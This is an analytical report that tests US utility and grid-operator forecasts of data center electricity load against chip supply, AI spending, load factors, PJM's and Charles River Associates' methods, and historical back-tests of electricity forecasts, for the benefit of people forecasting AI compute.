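London Economics concluded that many of the planned American data centers could not be built because there would not be enough chips for them. If the load forecasts were right, American data centers would need about 35 million chips from 2025 through 2030, or 90% of the roughly 39 million the world would make. The actual US share was below half, measured by either installed data center capacity (42 GW of 97 GW worldwide) or Nvidia's sales (47% in the year to January 2025).

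The arithmetic is sound, and one can reproduce the second step by starting with a 700 W chip, the rating of Nvidia's H100. The problem is in the fourth step, where London Economics took its growth rates from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, which also makes chips for phones, cars and washing machines. AI chips used a small part of the industry's capacity in 2023, so their output could grow much faster than the industry's, and it was already doing so. Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $18.4 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2024 to $35.6 billion a year later, while London Economics allowed for 19% growth in 2024. Higher prices and larger chips explain some of the difference.

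London Economics treated all new data center load as AI, although ordinary cloud servers also need power. With McKinsey's estimate that AI makes up 70% of new demand, the US share falls from 90% to 63%. The test also assumes that every new chip adds to load, but some will replace older chips in buildings that already have power. Accounting for those replacements would raise the US share.

If the United States gets half the world's supply and London Economics's other assumptions hold, chip output would need to grow by about 27% a year from 2024 to match the utilities' forecast of 57 GW. It would need to grow by a little over 40% a year to match the 90 GW that utilities were forecasting later in 2025. London Economics assumed about 10%, so its conclusion depends on AI chip output growing slowly.

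London Economics calculated that the entire world's chip output could support only 63 GW of growth in data center demand by 2030. By July 2026, BloombergNEF's chip-based model, which Walton reported, implied more than 90 GW of growth over the same period in the US alone. Chip supply still limits how much power data centers can draw, and the method is worth repeating, but the updated test no longer shows that the national total of utility forecasts is too high.

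### The spending test

In an October 2025 letter, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked instead whether anyone could afford the data centers. PJM's utilities had just requested large load adjustments for the 2026 forecast totaling 32 GW by 2028 and 60 GW by 2030, compared with 19 GW and 33 GW in the forecast PJM had published that January. The office wanted PJM to apply uniform standards of proof and count only projects with firm contracts and the money to build, because the households it represents would otherwise pay for unneeded capacity and lines. The letter cited London Economics on chips, so the two criticisms are not completely independent, although the office's test of spending uses different data.

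At about $30 billion per gigawatt, including the chips, 32 GW would cost $960 billion. The letter rounds this up to more than $1 trillion, which fits the 35 GW used at one point in the attached comments. The office compared the cost with American spending on AI data centers, which was $212 billion in 2024 and expected to be $325 billion in 2025. Spread over 2026 to 2028, the requests would have needed $320 billion a year, so PJM, with about a fifth of the US population, would have had to attract nearly as much as the whole country was expected to spend in 2025.

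Company spending has roughly doubled since then. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $650 billion in capital spending for the year. That figure is not directly comparable with the $325 billion, because it is global and includes items such as Amazon's warehouses, but leaves out other large builders such as Oracle. It is still a reasonable round number for repeating the calculation.

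The assumed cost per gigawatt may also have been too low. In September 2025 OpenAI and its partners described their Stargate program as 10 GW for $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The table shows what share of each spending level PJM's 32 GW would take.

| Annual spending | At $30 billion per GW | At $50 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| $325 billion (US, 2025) | 98% | 164% |
| $650 billion (four companies, 2026) | 49% | 82% |
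| $1,000 billion (hypothetical) | 32% | 53% |

PJM's share of the spending is probably more than a fifth, because it contains the world's largest data center market, in northern Virginia. In a 2025 report that the Maryland office cited, the Department of Energy put about 29% of new US data center load in PJM. If PJM received 30% of $650 billion every year from 2026 to 2028, at $30 billion per gigawatt, it would gain about 19.5 GW. That is close to the 19 GW in PJM's January 2025 forecast and far below the 32 GW its utilities later requested. If spending reached $1 trillion in both 2027 and 2028, PJM would gain about 26 GW.

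The spending test still suggests that the requests are too high, though by a smaller margin than in 2025. Meeting the 2028 requests would require spending to double again, or PJM to take an unusually large share. The test does not apply to PJM's published forecast, because PJM reviews utilities' submissions before adding them. In January 2026, after that review, PJM lowered its forecast of the summer 2027 peak from about 164 to 160 GW, according to Bloomberg Law's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). Utilities also cut their large-load figures in the fall of 2026, which suggests that some of the earlier requests were too high.

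The comparison is weaker for 2030. The 60 GW requested for that year would cost $1.8 trillion at the lower price, but nobody knows what technology companies will spend in 2029. An AI forecaster who used a guess about that spending to check a load forecast would be assuming the answer.

### The 25 GW estimate

Grid Strategies calculated the 25 GW overstatement by comparing the utilities' 90 GW with market analysts' estimates, which suggested that data center growth by 2030 was unlikely to go much above 65 GW. The excess is about 40% of the lower figure, and removing it would reduce forecast total peak growth from 166 to 141 GW.

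The report had an outside sponsor. Grid Strategies also favors building more high-voltage lines and devotes a section of the report to that cause. High load forecasts help that cause, so this finding goes against the consultancy's interest and deserves some extra weight. Wilson also played down the finding's importance, telling Utility Dive that 140 GW of growth would still be enormous.

The age of the benchmarks weakens the comparison. The 65 GW figure matches TD Cowen's May 2024 projection from chip shipments, made about a year and a half before the report. The second benchmark was the 60 GW of projects in Cleanview's database. Some of the other analysts used utilities' own data, so their estimates were not fully independent of the forecasts being tested. The forecasts were also incomplete. PacifiCorp, which serves several western states, had stopped counting new data centers because it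 expected them to bring their own power.

Analysts have since raised their estimates. McKinsey had already done so twice in 2024, and by BloombergNEF's 2026 figure the utilities' forecast is not overstated. EPRI's revised scenarios are less favorable to the forecast. If total US electricity use in 2030 is about 5,000 terawatt-hours, EPRI's 9% to 17% share for data centers is an average load of 51 to 97 GW. Subtracting today's 20 to 25 GW and assuming a load factor of 82% gives growth in peak load of roughly 35 to 91 GW. The utilities' 90 GW is at the top of that range, even though the electricity industry funds EPRI and EPRI had just raised its scenarios. The estimate of 25 GW is out of date, but 90 GW still looks more like a high case than a central one.

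Wilson offered another explanation, which may matter most to someone forecasting compute. The 90 GW that utilities forecast for 2030 might not arrive until 2032, because shortages of chips and equipment delay each project by a few months. If load grows linearly, 90 GW by 2032 would mean about 64 GW by 2030. A two-year delay would therefore explain the whole gap between the utilities' and analysts' forecasts, even if none of the requests were duplicates.

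### Load factors near 100%

Like the peak forecasts, the energy forecasts in the filings may be too high. Utilities expect electricity use to rise by 1,394 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030, including the update for SPP. An extra 166 GW running every hour of the year would use about 1,454 terawatt-hours, so the new load has an implied load factor of 96%, compared with about 60% for the whole US system. Wilson told Utility Dive that he at first thought the 96% was a mistake.

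Wilson and colleagues suspect that some forecasters used load factors of 95% or even 100% for data centers. Data centers run more steadily than other customers, but Dominion's large ones had a load factor of 82% in 2024, and Duke plans for 80%. Every site needs time for maintenance, and few keep all their equipment busy around the clock.

High assumed data center use can explain only part of the forecast growth in energy use. If all 90 GW of new data centers ran at full power all year, they would use 788 terawatt-hours. The other 76 GW of new peak load would have to account for the remaining 606 terawatt-hours, which requires a load factor of 91%, and factories, oil fields, homes and offices don't normally run that steadily. Some of the new energy use must come at times that don't add to the summer peak, such as electric heating in winter or cars charging at night. In New York's forecast,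 the new load has a load factor of 150%, which is possible only because heating adds energy use without raising the summer peak.

The criticism still holds after another year of AI growth, because faster growth doesn't reduce the maintenance a data center needs. Using a load factor of 82% instead of 100% for all 90 GW would remove about 142 terawatt-hours from the energy forecast, a tenth of the expected increase. The peak forecast would not change, so the correction matters when using the energy forecast to estimate how much work AI chips do, but not when estimating how many chips are installed.

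A federal forecast gives a further reason to doubt the energy figures. The Energy Information Administration expects U.S. electricity use to grow by 2% in both 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*), while the utilities' filings imply 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030. If the agency is right about the first two years, use would have to grow by more than 8% a year in the remaining three to reach the utilities' total. U.S. electricity use last grew that fast in the 1950s. Large campuses that start up together in 2028 could in principle produce such a jump, but a delay of a year or two seems more likely.

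### What signed contracts settle

Utilities' best answer to these criticisms is that they now have signed contracts. AEP's 84 GW of contracted load, for example, is hard to dismiss as requests that cost little to file. A developer who must pay for power it doesn't use has a strong reason to drop duplicate requests before signing, and requests to AEP Ohio fell from 30 to 13 GW after it imposed such terms.

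Contracts can still overstate how much power a site will draw, because their terms can encourage customers to contract for more than they expect to use. London Economics found minimum charges ranging from 50% to 85% of contracted capacity, and in several places customers also pay a penalty for exceeding the contract. If a company expects to use 100 MW and the minimum is 80%, it can contract for 125 MW and still have a minimum charge no higher than the charge for 100 MW of use. The larger contract also protects it against the penalty. With a 50% minimum, it could contract for 200 MW. It may have to pay for a bigger connection, which discourages this a little. An honest customer with a single site could therefore contract for at least a quarter more than it expects to use.

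The protection also depends on the customer's finances. The Maryland office pointed out that smaller cloud companies with heavy debts had become important builders of data centers and might be unable to pay the charges they had agreed to if AI revenue disappointed.

Dominion's fully signed agreements level off after 2028, and its forecast for later years seems to rest on the number of data centers it has connected each year in the past. Developers can't inflate that number by filing duplicate requests, but a forecast based on it mostly reflects how quickly Dominion can build substations. It would look much the same whether AI demand was growing 50% or 100% a year.

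## The case that load forecasts repeat the AI industry's own expectations

If a load forecast only repeats what technology companies have announced, it adds nothing to what an AI forecaster already knows, even if it is right. This objection depends only on where the numbers come from, not on duplicate requests or how utilities earn their profits.

### From one company's plan to a national total

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a single company decision has produced four or five documents that look like separate sources. According to Xie and colleagues, Meta announced the campus in December 2024 at 2 GW and expanded it in 2026 to 5 GW of computing capacity. The state regulator approved three gas units totaling about 2.26 GW, and up to 1.5 GW of solar, for the utility Entergy Louisiana to serve the campus. The campus then belongs in Entergy's load forecast, in the regional grid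 operator's forecast, and in the Form 714 filings that Grid Strategies adds up. Reporters quote the national total, and AI forecasters read it as a sign of future demand for compute.

PJM's data center figures originate in the same way. PJM has no queue of its own for large loads and relies on utilities to submit them, as PJM Inside Lines explained in September 2026. An article in the energy news outlet Energy Connects described the forecasts as starting with developers' requests, which pass through the utilities to the grid operator. PJM can't use its regressions to check the figures, because they don't model data centers.

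Each step can still improve the forecast. A utility knows which customers have signed contracts, and PJM has some idea how much of their requested capacity finished data centers use. These corrections address how much of a plan will be carried out, but they don't test whether Meta is right to think it will need 5 GW in one part of Louisiana.

Outside estimates don't fully solve this problem, because several of them also draw on utilities' data or announced projects. A load forecast may match one of these estimates because both include Hyperion.

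### Consultants' projections inside PJM's forecast

PJM made a check of this sort for its January 2026 forecast, and the check affected the result. According to Mooney, PJM found in November 2025 that national projections from McKinsey and others supported up to about 30 GW of data center growth in its region between 2025 and 2030, half of the roughly 60 GW its utilities had requested. PJM put its share of the country's data centers at about 40%, so if that share stays constant, 30 GW of growth in its region corresponds to about 75 GW nationally.

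PJM then used the national projections to shrink the requests without firm commitments, which were "significantly beyond what could fit into a top-down framework". Before 2030 it counted none of them. From 2030 it halved them in most zones, unless the utility had already done so, and in many zones it also scaled them down to fit the national projections. A 1,000 MW request without a contract in the territory of PPL, the Pennsylvania utility, would count as 700 MW after PJM's utilization assumption and 350 MW after the halving, and the national scaling would reduce it further.

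The effect varies a lot between utilities. PJM treated Dominion's whole data center forecast as firm because it didn't exceed the projects with signed agreements, so the consultants' projections hardly matter there. It also accepted AEP's uncommitted total, because AEP had already cut it to less than half of what customers were asking for. But the 2030s figures for the PPL and FirstEnergy zones depend partly on what McKinsey and others think AI will need. If those firms raised their estimates, PJM's method would accept more of the same requests.

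PJM relied on published projections for the later years of its forecast, which weakens one of the better arguments for load forecasts, that they look further ahead than chip makers' accounts. PJM's near-term figures depend mostly on contracts. Its *Load Forecast Report* (2026) explains that separating firm from uncertain projects lowered the forecast for large loads in those years.

### The Charles River Associates forecast

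For the forecast due in January 2027, PJM went further and commissioned Charles River Associates (CRA) to project data center load in the region from 2027 to 2047. PJM's board had asked for more outside review, according to *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments* (Bobbio, 2026). *LAS Meeting* (Stover and Patria, 2026), presented on August 26, describes CRA's method. CRA estimates national demand for computing, lowers it where physical limits bind, and gives PJM a fixed share. It uses data on individual projects to decide where and when the load appears, but national demand and the limits set the total. The project data, the input most likely to include private information, therefore has little influence on the total, which matters most to an AI forecaster.

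CRA divides national demand into computing unrelated to AI, training AI models, and inference, which means running trained models for users. For computing unrelated to AI, it assumes that data centers will add the same number of gigawatts each year as they did on average from 2015 to 2021. It ends the window in 2021 because data center companies' investment memos first mentioned AI in 2022.

The training estimate starts from Epoch AI's database of notable AI models. CRA's starting values multiply out as follows:

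1. An average notable model takes 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and developers release 170 such models, for a total of about 2.4 × 10²⁷.
2. Final training runs make up 10% of the compute that developers spend on research and development, so the full amount is about 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations.
3. A chip performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and is busy 90% of the time, which gives 2.8 × 10²² operations a year. The work needs about 850,000 chips.
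4. Each chip draws 700 W. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.84, and cooling and other overhead by 1.1. The result is about 1.2 GW.

That is the load of one large campus, so the forecast for later years depends almost entirely on growth rates. CRA has the number of notable models growing by 11% a year, the speed of chips by 34% and the power each chip draws by 10%. The compute used to train an average model has been growing by a factor of 4.3 a year. Training power would then grow each year by a factor of

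4.3 × 1.11 × 1.10 / 1.34 ≈ 3.9

CRA doesn't expect this to continue, because it thinks developers will run out of public data to train on. It takes 2028 as the expected date, from Epoch AI's work on the subject, and is about 95% confident that the data will run out by 2030. It therefore cuts the factor of 4.3 to a half by 2028 and to a quarter by 2030. A quarter of 4.3 is 1.075, or growth of 7.5% a year, and the calculation becomes

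1.075 × 1.11 × 1.10 / 1.34 ≈ 0.98

Training power then shrinks by 2% a year, which is the decline CRA shows after 2032. The 7.5% growth rate seems to come only from dividing the multiplier of 4.3 by four. CRA could as easily have divided the growth itself. A multiplier of 4.3 is growth of 330% a year, and a quarter of that is about 83%, so training power would rise by 66% a year instead of falling. An estimate of when the data runs out is no reason to prefer either method. The 7.5% rate is also close to the break-even point, since training power rises whenever compute per model grows by more than about 10% a year.

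For inference, CRA multiplies the share of people who use AI by how much each of them uses it. It starts in 2025 with half of individuals using AI personally and 40% using it at work. Adoption then follows the curve of US internet adoption, but faster, with personal use reaching 90% around 2032. Usage per person grows in line with mobile internet traffic. CRA removes 15% of usage by 2029 because it assumes people will run some models on their own devices. In its forecast, inference power grows by 75% a year until 2032, or about 16-fold in five years, and by 6% a year after that. All three parts together grow by 17% a year before 2032 and 3% afterward.

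CRA then applies ceilings based on the supply of chips, metals and electricity generation. The research firm Omdia expects the shortage of one critical chip packaging material to reach 40% by 2028. Among metals, the consultancy CRU found the greatest risk in copper, mostly between 2027 and 2030. CRA itself estimated how much generation PJM could have, and found a shortfall that reaches about 30 GW in the first half of the 2030s if load follows PJM's 2026 forecast. Money wouldn't quickly remove this limit. S&P Global reported Patria's explanation that being willing to pay more doesn't immediately produce more gas turbines.

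The rule for combining demand with the ceilings is

Dₜ = min(Cₜ₋₁, Dₜ₋₁) × (1 + gₜ)

where D is demand, C is the lowest ceiling and g is the growth rate from the demand forecast. With invented numbers, suppose demand starts at 100 GW and grows by 20% a year, and a chip shortage limits the second year to 110 GW.

| GW | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand without limits | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 |
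| Ceiling | 150 | 110 | 200 | 250 |
| Forecast | 100 | 110 | 132 | 158 |

The shortage ends after one year, but the forecast remains permanently 8% below unconstrained demand. CRA reasons that companies unable to build will become more efficient, adopt AI later or be priced out, so the missing demand doesn't come back. That may be right, but a company that couldn't get enough chips one year might buy more the next. Under this rule, constraints can lower the forecast but never raise it, so a limit higher than demand has no effect.

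None of CRA's scenarios has more demand for AI than its base case. In the "abundance" scenario, turbine makers expand faster and PJM gets more power plants, but AI adoption is the same as in the base case. A second scenario has less power and more efficient chips, and a third has lower adoption. The forecast therefore gives an AI forecaster little information about whether demand for AI could grow faster than CRA expects.

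CRA assigns PJM 35% of national demand, based on its share of existing data centers and those under construction, and holds that share constant unless limits specific to PJM prevent it. A year earlier, PJM had assumed a share of about 40%. With national growth of 75 GW, the five-point difference amounts to nearly 4 GW.

CRA turns to individual projects only after this. It merges the utilities' submissions with the commercial databases DatacenterHawk and Cleanview, removes duplicates, and groups each company's buildings within two miles of each other into campuses. It uses earlier projects to estimate how likely each project is to advance, wait or drop out. If the known projects fall short of the national path, CRA fills the gap with generic ones. If there are too many for the grid, some move to another region, some run on their own power plants for a few years, and the rest wait.

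The growth rates above are provisional because CRA labeled its August charts as not final. CRA planned to present its final results on October 14, 2026, but according to PJM's *Load Analysis Subcommittee* web page, that meeting dealt with electric vehicles and with customers' own solar panels and batteries. The page lists CRA's review of the data center forecast among the papers for November 2.

Calling the Charles River Associates (CRA) forecast "independent" also needs some care, because nearly all the numbers behind its training estimate come from Epoch AI, whose data AI forecasters already use. If they project training compute from Epoch AI's database and then check the result against CRA's forecast, they are mostly comparing Epoch AI with itself. CRA's ties to its clients are a smaller problem for AI forecasters. CRA (2026) told the subcommittee in July that it serves many utility and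 data center clients, and that it screens its staff and separates information to keep project teams unbiased. There is no particular reason to doubt this.

CRA's and the utilities' forecasts may also have become less independent. Under the schedule that Bobbio presented, CRA planned to meet the utilities in September to discuss the differences between its preliminary forecast and their submissions. By early November, the utilities had lowered their large-load forecasts so far that PJM's special purchase of power could shrink by up to about 90%, according to the Jefferies estimate that Howland reported. It is unclear whether the meetings contributed to those cuts. If they did, a close match between the two forecasts in January will be partly a result of the meetings.

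### Testing the assumptions against 2026

The assumption about data is hard to test in 2026 because CRA expects the slowdown later. The evidence so far shows no sign of it. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3 times a year. The record was 237 MW in August 2024 and reached about 950 MW with xAI's Colossus 2. These figures cover only the largest site, not all training, and a large site can also serve users. But companies are still enlarging campuses that won't be complete until around or after 2028. Meta more than doubled the planned size of Hyperion in 2026, which would be odd if it expected its need for compute to level off soon, though it could be planning for inference.

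There are better reasons to doubt the assumption than the size of new sites. Running out of public text would limit one way of training models, but developers can also train on text that models generate or reward models for solving problems correctly. Both methods use a lot of compute and don't need new public data. CRA attributes 90% of research and development compute to work other than final training runs, and it isn't obvious why a shortage of text would slow that work at the same rate. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI considered data, power, chips and delays in moving data between chips, and concluded that training runs could probably keep growing at their recent pace until 2030. CRA took the date from Epoch AI's work on data and drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from it.

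This probably makes CRA's unconstrained demand too low from about 2028. The final forecast may be less affected, because higher demand wouldn't change it in the early 2030s if power or chips limit construction then. The error would show up after 2038, when CRA applies no transmission or general power limit and its result depends heavily on the demand path, in which training is shrinking.

The adoption assumption explains only a small part of the growth CRA forecasts. If half of individuals used AI in 2025, a rise to 90% would increase adoption by a factor of 1.8, while CRA has inference power growing 16-fold between 2027 and 2032. The remaining factor of at least nine must come from people using AI more, or from other changes in the calculation. Mobile internet traffic is a weak guide to how much each person's use of AI will grow. A person can only watch so much video on a phone, but a software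 agent that works on a task for hours can use far more compute than the person who started it could use by chatting. CRA may therefore have set usage too low even if its adoption curve is correct, although smaller, cheaper models would reduce the compute needed for each task.

The low-adoption scenario is weaker still. CRA caps individual use at 60% because a Gallup poll found that 39% of people think AI does more harm than good. People often use things they disapprove of, such as social media, so an opinion poll is a poor basis for that cap. The rest of the adoption path doesn't seem to be based on any 2026 measurement either. An AI forecaster with better data on AI use by people and companies should trust that data over CRA's inference figure.

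### What a second forecast is worth

The cost of dependence can be worked out. Suppose two forecasts each have a typical error (a standard deviation) of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is a quarter of σ² + σ² + 2ρσ², so the error of the average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two forecasts each have an error of 30% and the errors are unrelated, averaging them reduces the error to 21%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has an error of 28%, so the second forecast is almost useless. The average of n forecasts has an error of σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n), where σ is the error of each forecast and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.8, adding more forecasts doesn't help much.

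| Forecasts averaged | Error if unrelated | Error if correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 21% | 28% |
| 5 | 13% | 27% |
| 10 | 9% | 27% |

If forecasts have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, any number of them is worth at most 1.25 independent forecasts. Someone who reads a utility's plan, PJM's total, the Grid Strategies report and three consultants' forecasts may feel well informed but be only slightly better informed than someone who read just one of them.

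A crude source can improve a forecast more than a good one if its errors have a different cause. Suppose a forecaster combines a forecast that has a 30% error with an estimate that has an unrelated 50% error. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance puts about a quarter of the weight on the worse estimate and gives a combined error of 26%. Adding a second 30% forecast instead, with errors that have a 0.8 correlation with the first, would reduce the error less.

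The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between AI forecasters' errors and utilities' errors, and doing so would require many old forecasts of the same quantity. The correlation probably differs between parts of a forecast. It should be close to 1 for CRA's training estimate and a projection from Epoch AI's data, and near zero for a utility's estimate of how long a substation takes to build.

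### What utilities know that announcements leave out

Defenders of load forecasts can reply that the chain carries facts as well as expectations. Hyperion shows this too. Meta's announcement was easy to make, and Meta could have withdrawn it. But Meta has also agreed by contract to cover the revenue that Entergy needs to pay for the new plants, according to Xie and colleagues. The contract is much stronger evidence than the announcement of how serious Meta is, and an analyst would find it in the utility's dealings with its regulator.

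Permits provide similar evidence. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and the developer Crusoe are building in Abilene, Texas, takes power from the grid and also has permits for about 360 MW of on-site gas turbines. A company has to apply for a turbine permit whether or not it tells investors about it. PJM now collects more of this information. Its request template for the 2027 forecast, as Mooney described it, asks for the owner and location of each facility, whether the developer controls the site and has its permits, the stage of the project, and who is financially responsible. Most of these are facts that somebody can check and that a speech about the future of AI wouldn't include.

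Meter readings, such as the summer 2025 data center peaks in PJM's accuracy report, depend least on anybody's opinion. Boyd (2026) explains in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that PJM compiles these figures from data that utilities submit, rather than measuring the load itself. A utility could in principle misclassify a customer, but the power a data center has drawn doesn't depend on whether McKinsey's forecast for 2030 is right.

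Some evidence about construction comes from outside utilities and grid operators. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), by economists at the Federal Reserve, forecasts national data center investment from records of individual projects. Its results still reflect developers' plans, but they don't depend on how a utility discounts those plans or which consultants a grid operator chooses, so they can serve as a check on both.

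The table ranks the documents by how much new information they can give someone who already follows chip sales, company spending and public data on AI models, starting with the most independent.

| Document | What it adds | What still comes from the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Meter readings | Power that data centers have drawn | Nothing, but they cover only the past |
| Permits and substations under construction | Money and work already committed to a known site | The planned size of the site |
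| Signed service agreements with deposits | Minimum payments and start dates | The customer's view of AI demand |
| Utility forecasts and resource plans | Confidential projects, discounts from experience | Most requested sizes and dates |
| Interconnection queues | Sites that nobody has announced | Sizes, dates and the decision to apply |
| Grid operator forecasts | Screening by contract status | The utilities' figures, and for later years some consultants' projections |
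| Top-down forecasts such as CRA's | Limits on turbines, chips and copper | Nearly all of the demand estimate |
| National totals in reports and the press | Corrections to filing errors | Everything in the documents they add up |

The order is approximate. A utility forecast that consists mostly of signed contracts should rank higher than one that applies a flat discount to its queue. CRA's work on turbines is also more useful than its low rank suggests, because few AI forecasters follow turbine orders and the work is relevant to whether companies can find power for chips they have already bought.

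The most independent documents also cover the shortest period. Meter readings cover last summer, and a substation under construction may be evidence about the next two or three years. Only the documents in the lower half of the table cover the mid-2030s in any detail. Contracts are a reasonable compromise because they can run for more than a decade. It would help if PJM published the project-stage entries from its template every year, because anyone could then count the megawatts that had moved from study to signed contract since the previous year, without knowing what any technology company or consultant expected AI to need.

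## How earlier electricity and data center forecasts turned out

A back-test compares an old forecast with the demand that utilities later metered, which helps show how far wrong a forecast is likely to be. Knowing where a forecast's numbers come from doesn't show this. American utilities have published long-range forecasts for half a century, and data centers went through an earlier boom around 2000, so there are forecasts from before AI to check.

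### The national forecasts of the 1970s

Electricity demand in the Pacific Northwest grew by 7% a year in the 20 years before the early 1970s, doubling every ten years. Forecasters assumed this growth would continue and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. To prevent them, the Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, began building five nuclear plants. According to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Stephen Bessasparis of the consultancy E3, the energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend, and the agency finished only one of the five. In July 1983 it announced that it couldn't pay $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest public bond failure in US history. Some customers in the region still pay for reactors that never produced electricity.

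Forecasters made the same mistake nationally. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which oversaw the grid's reliability, asked utilities every year how much growth they expected over the next ten years. The table gives some of the averages from *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

| Forecast made in | 1977 | 1979 | 1981 | 1983 | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 1992 |
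|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth per year | 5.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

In the late 1970s some forecasting groups expected electricity demand to grow about 6% a year over the coming decade, but it grew about half as fast. Over ten years, annual growth of 6% adds 79% and 3% adds 34%, so their forecasts for the end of the decade were about a third too high.

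If each year's forecast is drawn as a line starting from that year's demand, the lines spread out like a fan, each flatter than the last. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, noted that NERC had lowered its projected growth rate every year since it began publishing in 1974. Repeated cuts are a worse sign than a large error. Planners who used all the information they had would raise their forecasts about as often as they lowered them, because any foreseeable cut would already be in the forecast. The utilities cut their projected growth rate eight years in a row between 1977 and 1985. If each revision had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of eight straight cuts would have been 1 in 256. This is only a rough test, because each forecast covered a ten-year period starting a year later than the one before, but it suggests that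 planners accepted the slowdown far too gradually.

Many of the earlier forecasts simply extended past growth. According to *Electric Load Forecasting* (1983), this method couldn't handle sectors of the economy growing at different rates, and the Arab oil embargo then made past consumption a poor guide to the future. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, attributes the errors to an unexpectedly slow economy and higher electricity prices. The industry either expected the price rises to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back. NREL also cites appliance efficiency standards, utilities' conservation programs and factories that generated their own power as causes.

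By the mid-1980s, forecasters had cut their growth forecasts a little too far. The 1985 forecast was for growth of 2.2% a year, but electricity sales grew 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995. If the two figures measure the same thing, the forecast was about 4% too low after ten years. Some people in the industry came to think that NERC's forecasts were always too low. One of the *Letters to the Editor* in Public Utilities Fortnightly disputed this in 2004, partly because forecasts assume average weather while the actual peak depends on how hot the summer was.

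### Utility resource plans in the 2000s and 2010s

US electricity demand stopped growing around 2007, and forecasts were again too high. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compares the plans that 12 western utilities filed in the early and mid-2000s with their customers' actual use up to 2014. The study came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a federal laboratory. On average the utilities expected energy use to grow by 1.6% a year, but it didn't grow. Eleven of the 12 forecast too much growth. Over the whole period their forecasts exceeded actual use by about 7.5%, ranging from 19% too high at Portland General Electric to 2% too low at NorthWestern Energy.

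The peak forecasts were less consistent. Eight of the 11 utilities that reported them expected too much growth, but in Los Angeles the peak grew by 1.8% a year, compared with a forecast of 0.3%.

The main cause was the recession that began in 2008. A 2005 plan could not reasonably have predicted it, but the utilities kept overestimating load in the plans they filed afterwards because they expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had from earlier recessions. *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, a later article on the same group of utilities, also attributes the errors mainly to optimistic economic assumptions. Utilities with more complex models made only slightly smaller errors.

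Carvallo and colleagues also found that utilities with a larger share of industrial customers tended to make larger errors, partly because these customers usually tell a utility when they plan to arrive or expand but rarely when they plan to close or shrink. A forecast that relies on what large customers report will therefore include most of their planned growth but few of their closures and reductions. Data centers are also large customers, and utilities now learn about them in much the same way.

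The power plants that these utilities added did not closely follow changes in their customers' demand. When a utility raises its spending on plants and lines, as AEP did in 2026, the increase is therefore weaker evidence about future load than it might seem.

Other studies used larger samples. The energy nonprofit RMI concluded in *The Billion-Dollar Costs of Forecasting Electricity Demand* (2017) that planners had over-forecast demand by about one percentage point for each year they looked ahead. Sward and colleagues repeated RMI's analysis with peak forecasts from 2006 to 2023. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Customers Pay When Big Utilities Make Big Errors In Electricity Forecasts* (2019) covers energy sales at seven of the ten largest utilities.

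| Study | Forecasts | Average excess over actual demand |
|---|---|---|
| Carvallo and colleagues | Energy use, 12 western utilities, mid-2000s to 2014 | 7.5% over the whole period |
| RMI | Peak demand, US planners, about a decade to 2017 | Roughly 10% at ten years |
| Sward and colleagues | Peak demand, US planning areas, 2006 to 2023 | 8% at five years, 17% at ten |
| Institute for Local Self-Reliance | Energy sales, seven large utilities, from about 2006 | 17% over three years |

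RMI wants utilities to build fewer large power plants, and the institute campaigns against monopoly utilities, so both had a reason to publicize errors in this direction. Berkeley Lab had no such reason and found errors in the same direction. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Das, Koomey and Schmidt, 2025) also found them when it compared forecasts with actual generation for 14 utilities and grid operators that produce about three quarters of US electricity.

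An average error of 8% in the forecast peak implies a much larger error in forecast growth. Utilities expect the national peak to rise by 166 GW, a fifth of the 2025 level, to about 996 GW by 2030. If that is 8% too high, the actual peak will be 922 GW and growth will be 92 GW, a little over half of what utilities expect. The 25 GW that Grid Strategies thought utilities had overstated is less than 3% of the forecast peak, which would be an unusually small error by the standard of the past two decades.

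### The internet electricity scare

In May 1999, Forbes published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. In the article, which opens *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), they claimed that it took a pound of coal to create, package, store and move two megabytes of data. They estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that all computers and chips used 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect half the grid to be powering the digital economy within a decade.

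American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* reproduces Mills's calculation, in which at least 100 million devices on the internet each used hundreds or thousands of kilowatt-hours a year, for a total of 290 TWh. For 100 million devices, that averages 2,900 kilowatt-hours each, or about 330 watts day and night. Mills assumed that a computer and monitor drew 1,000 watts in use, but the measured figure was 150 to 200 watts, according to Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*.

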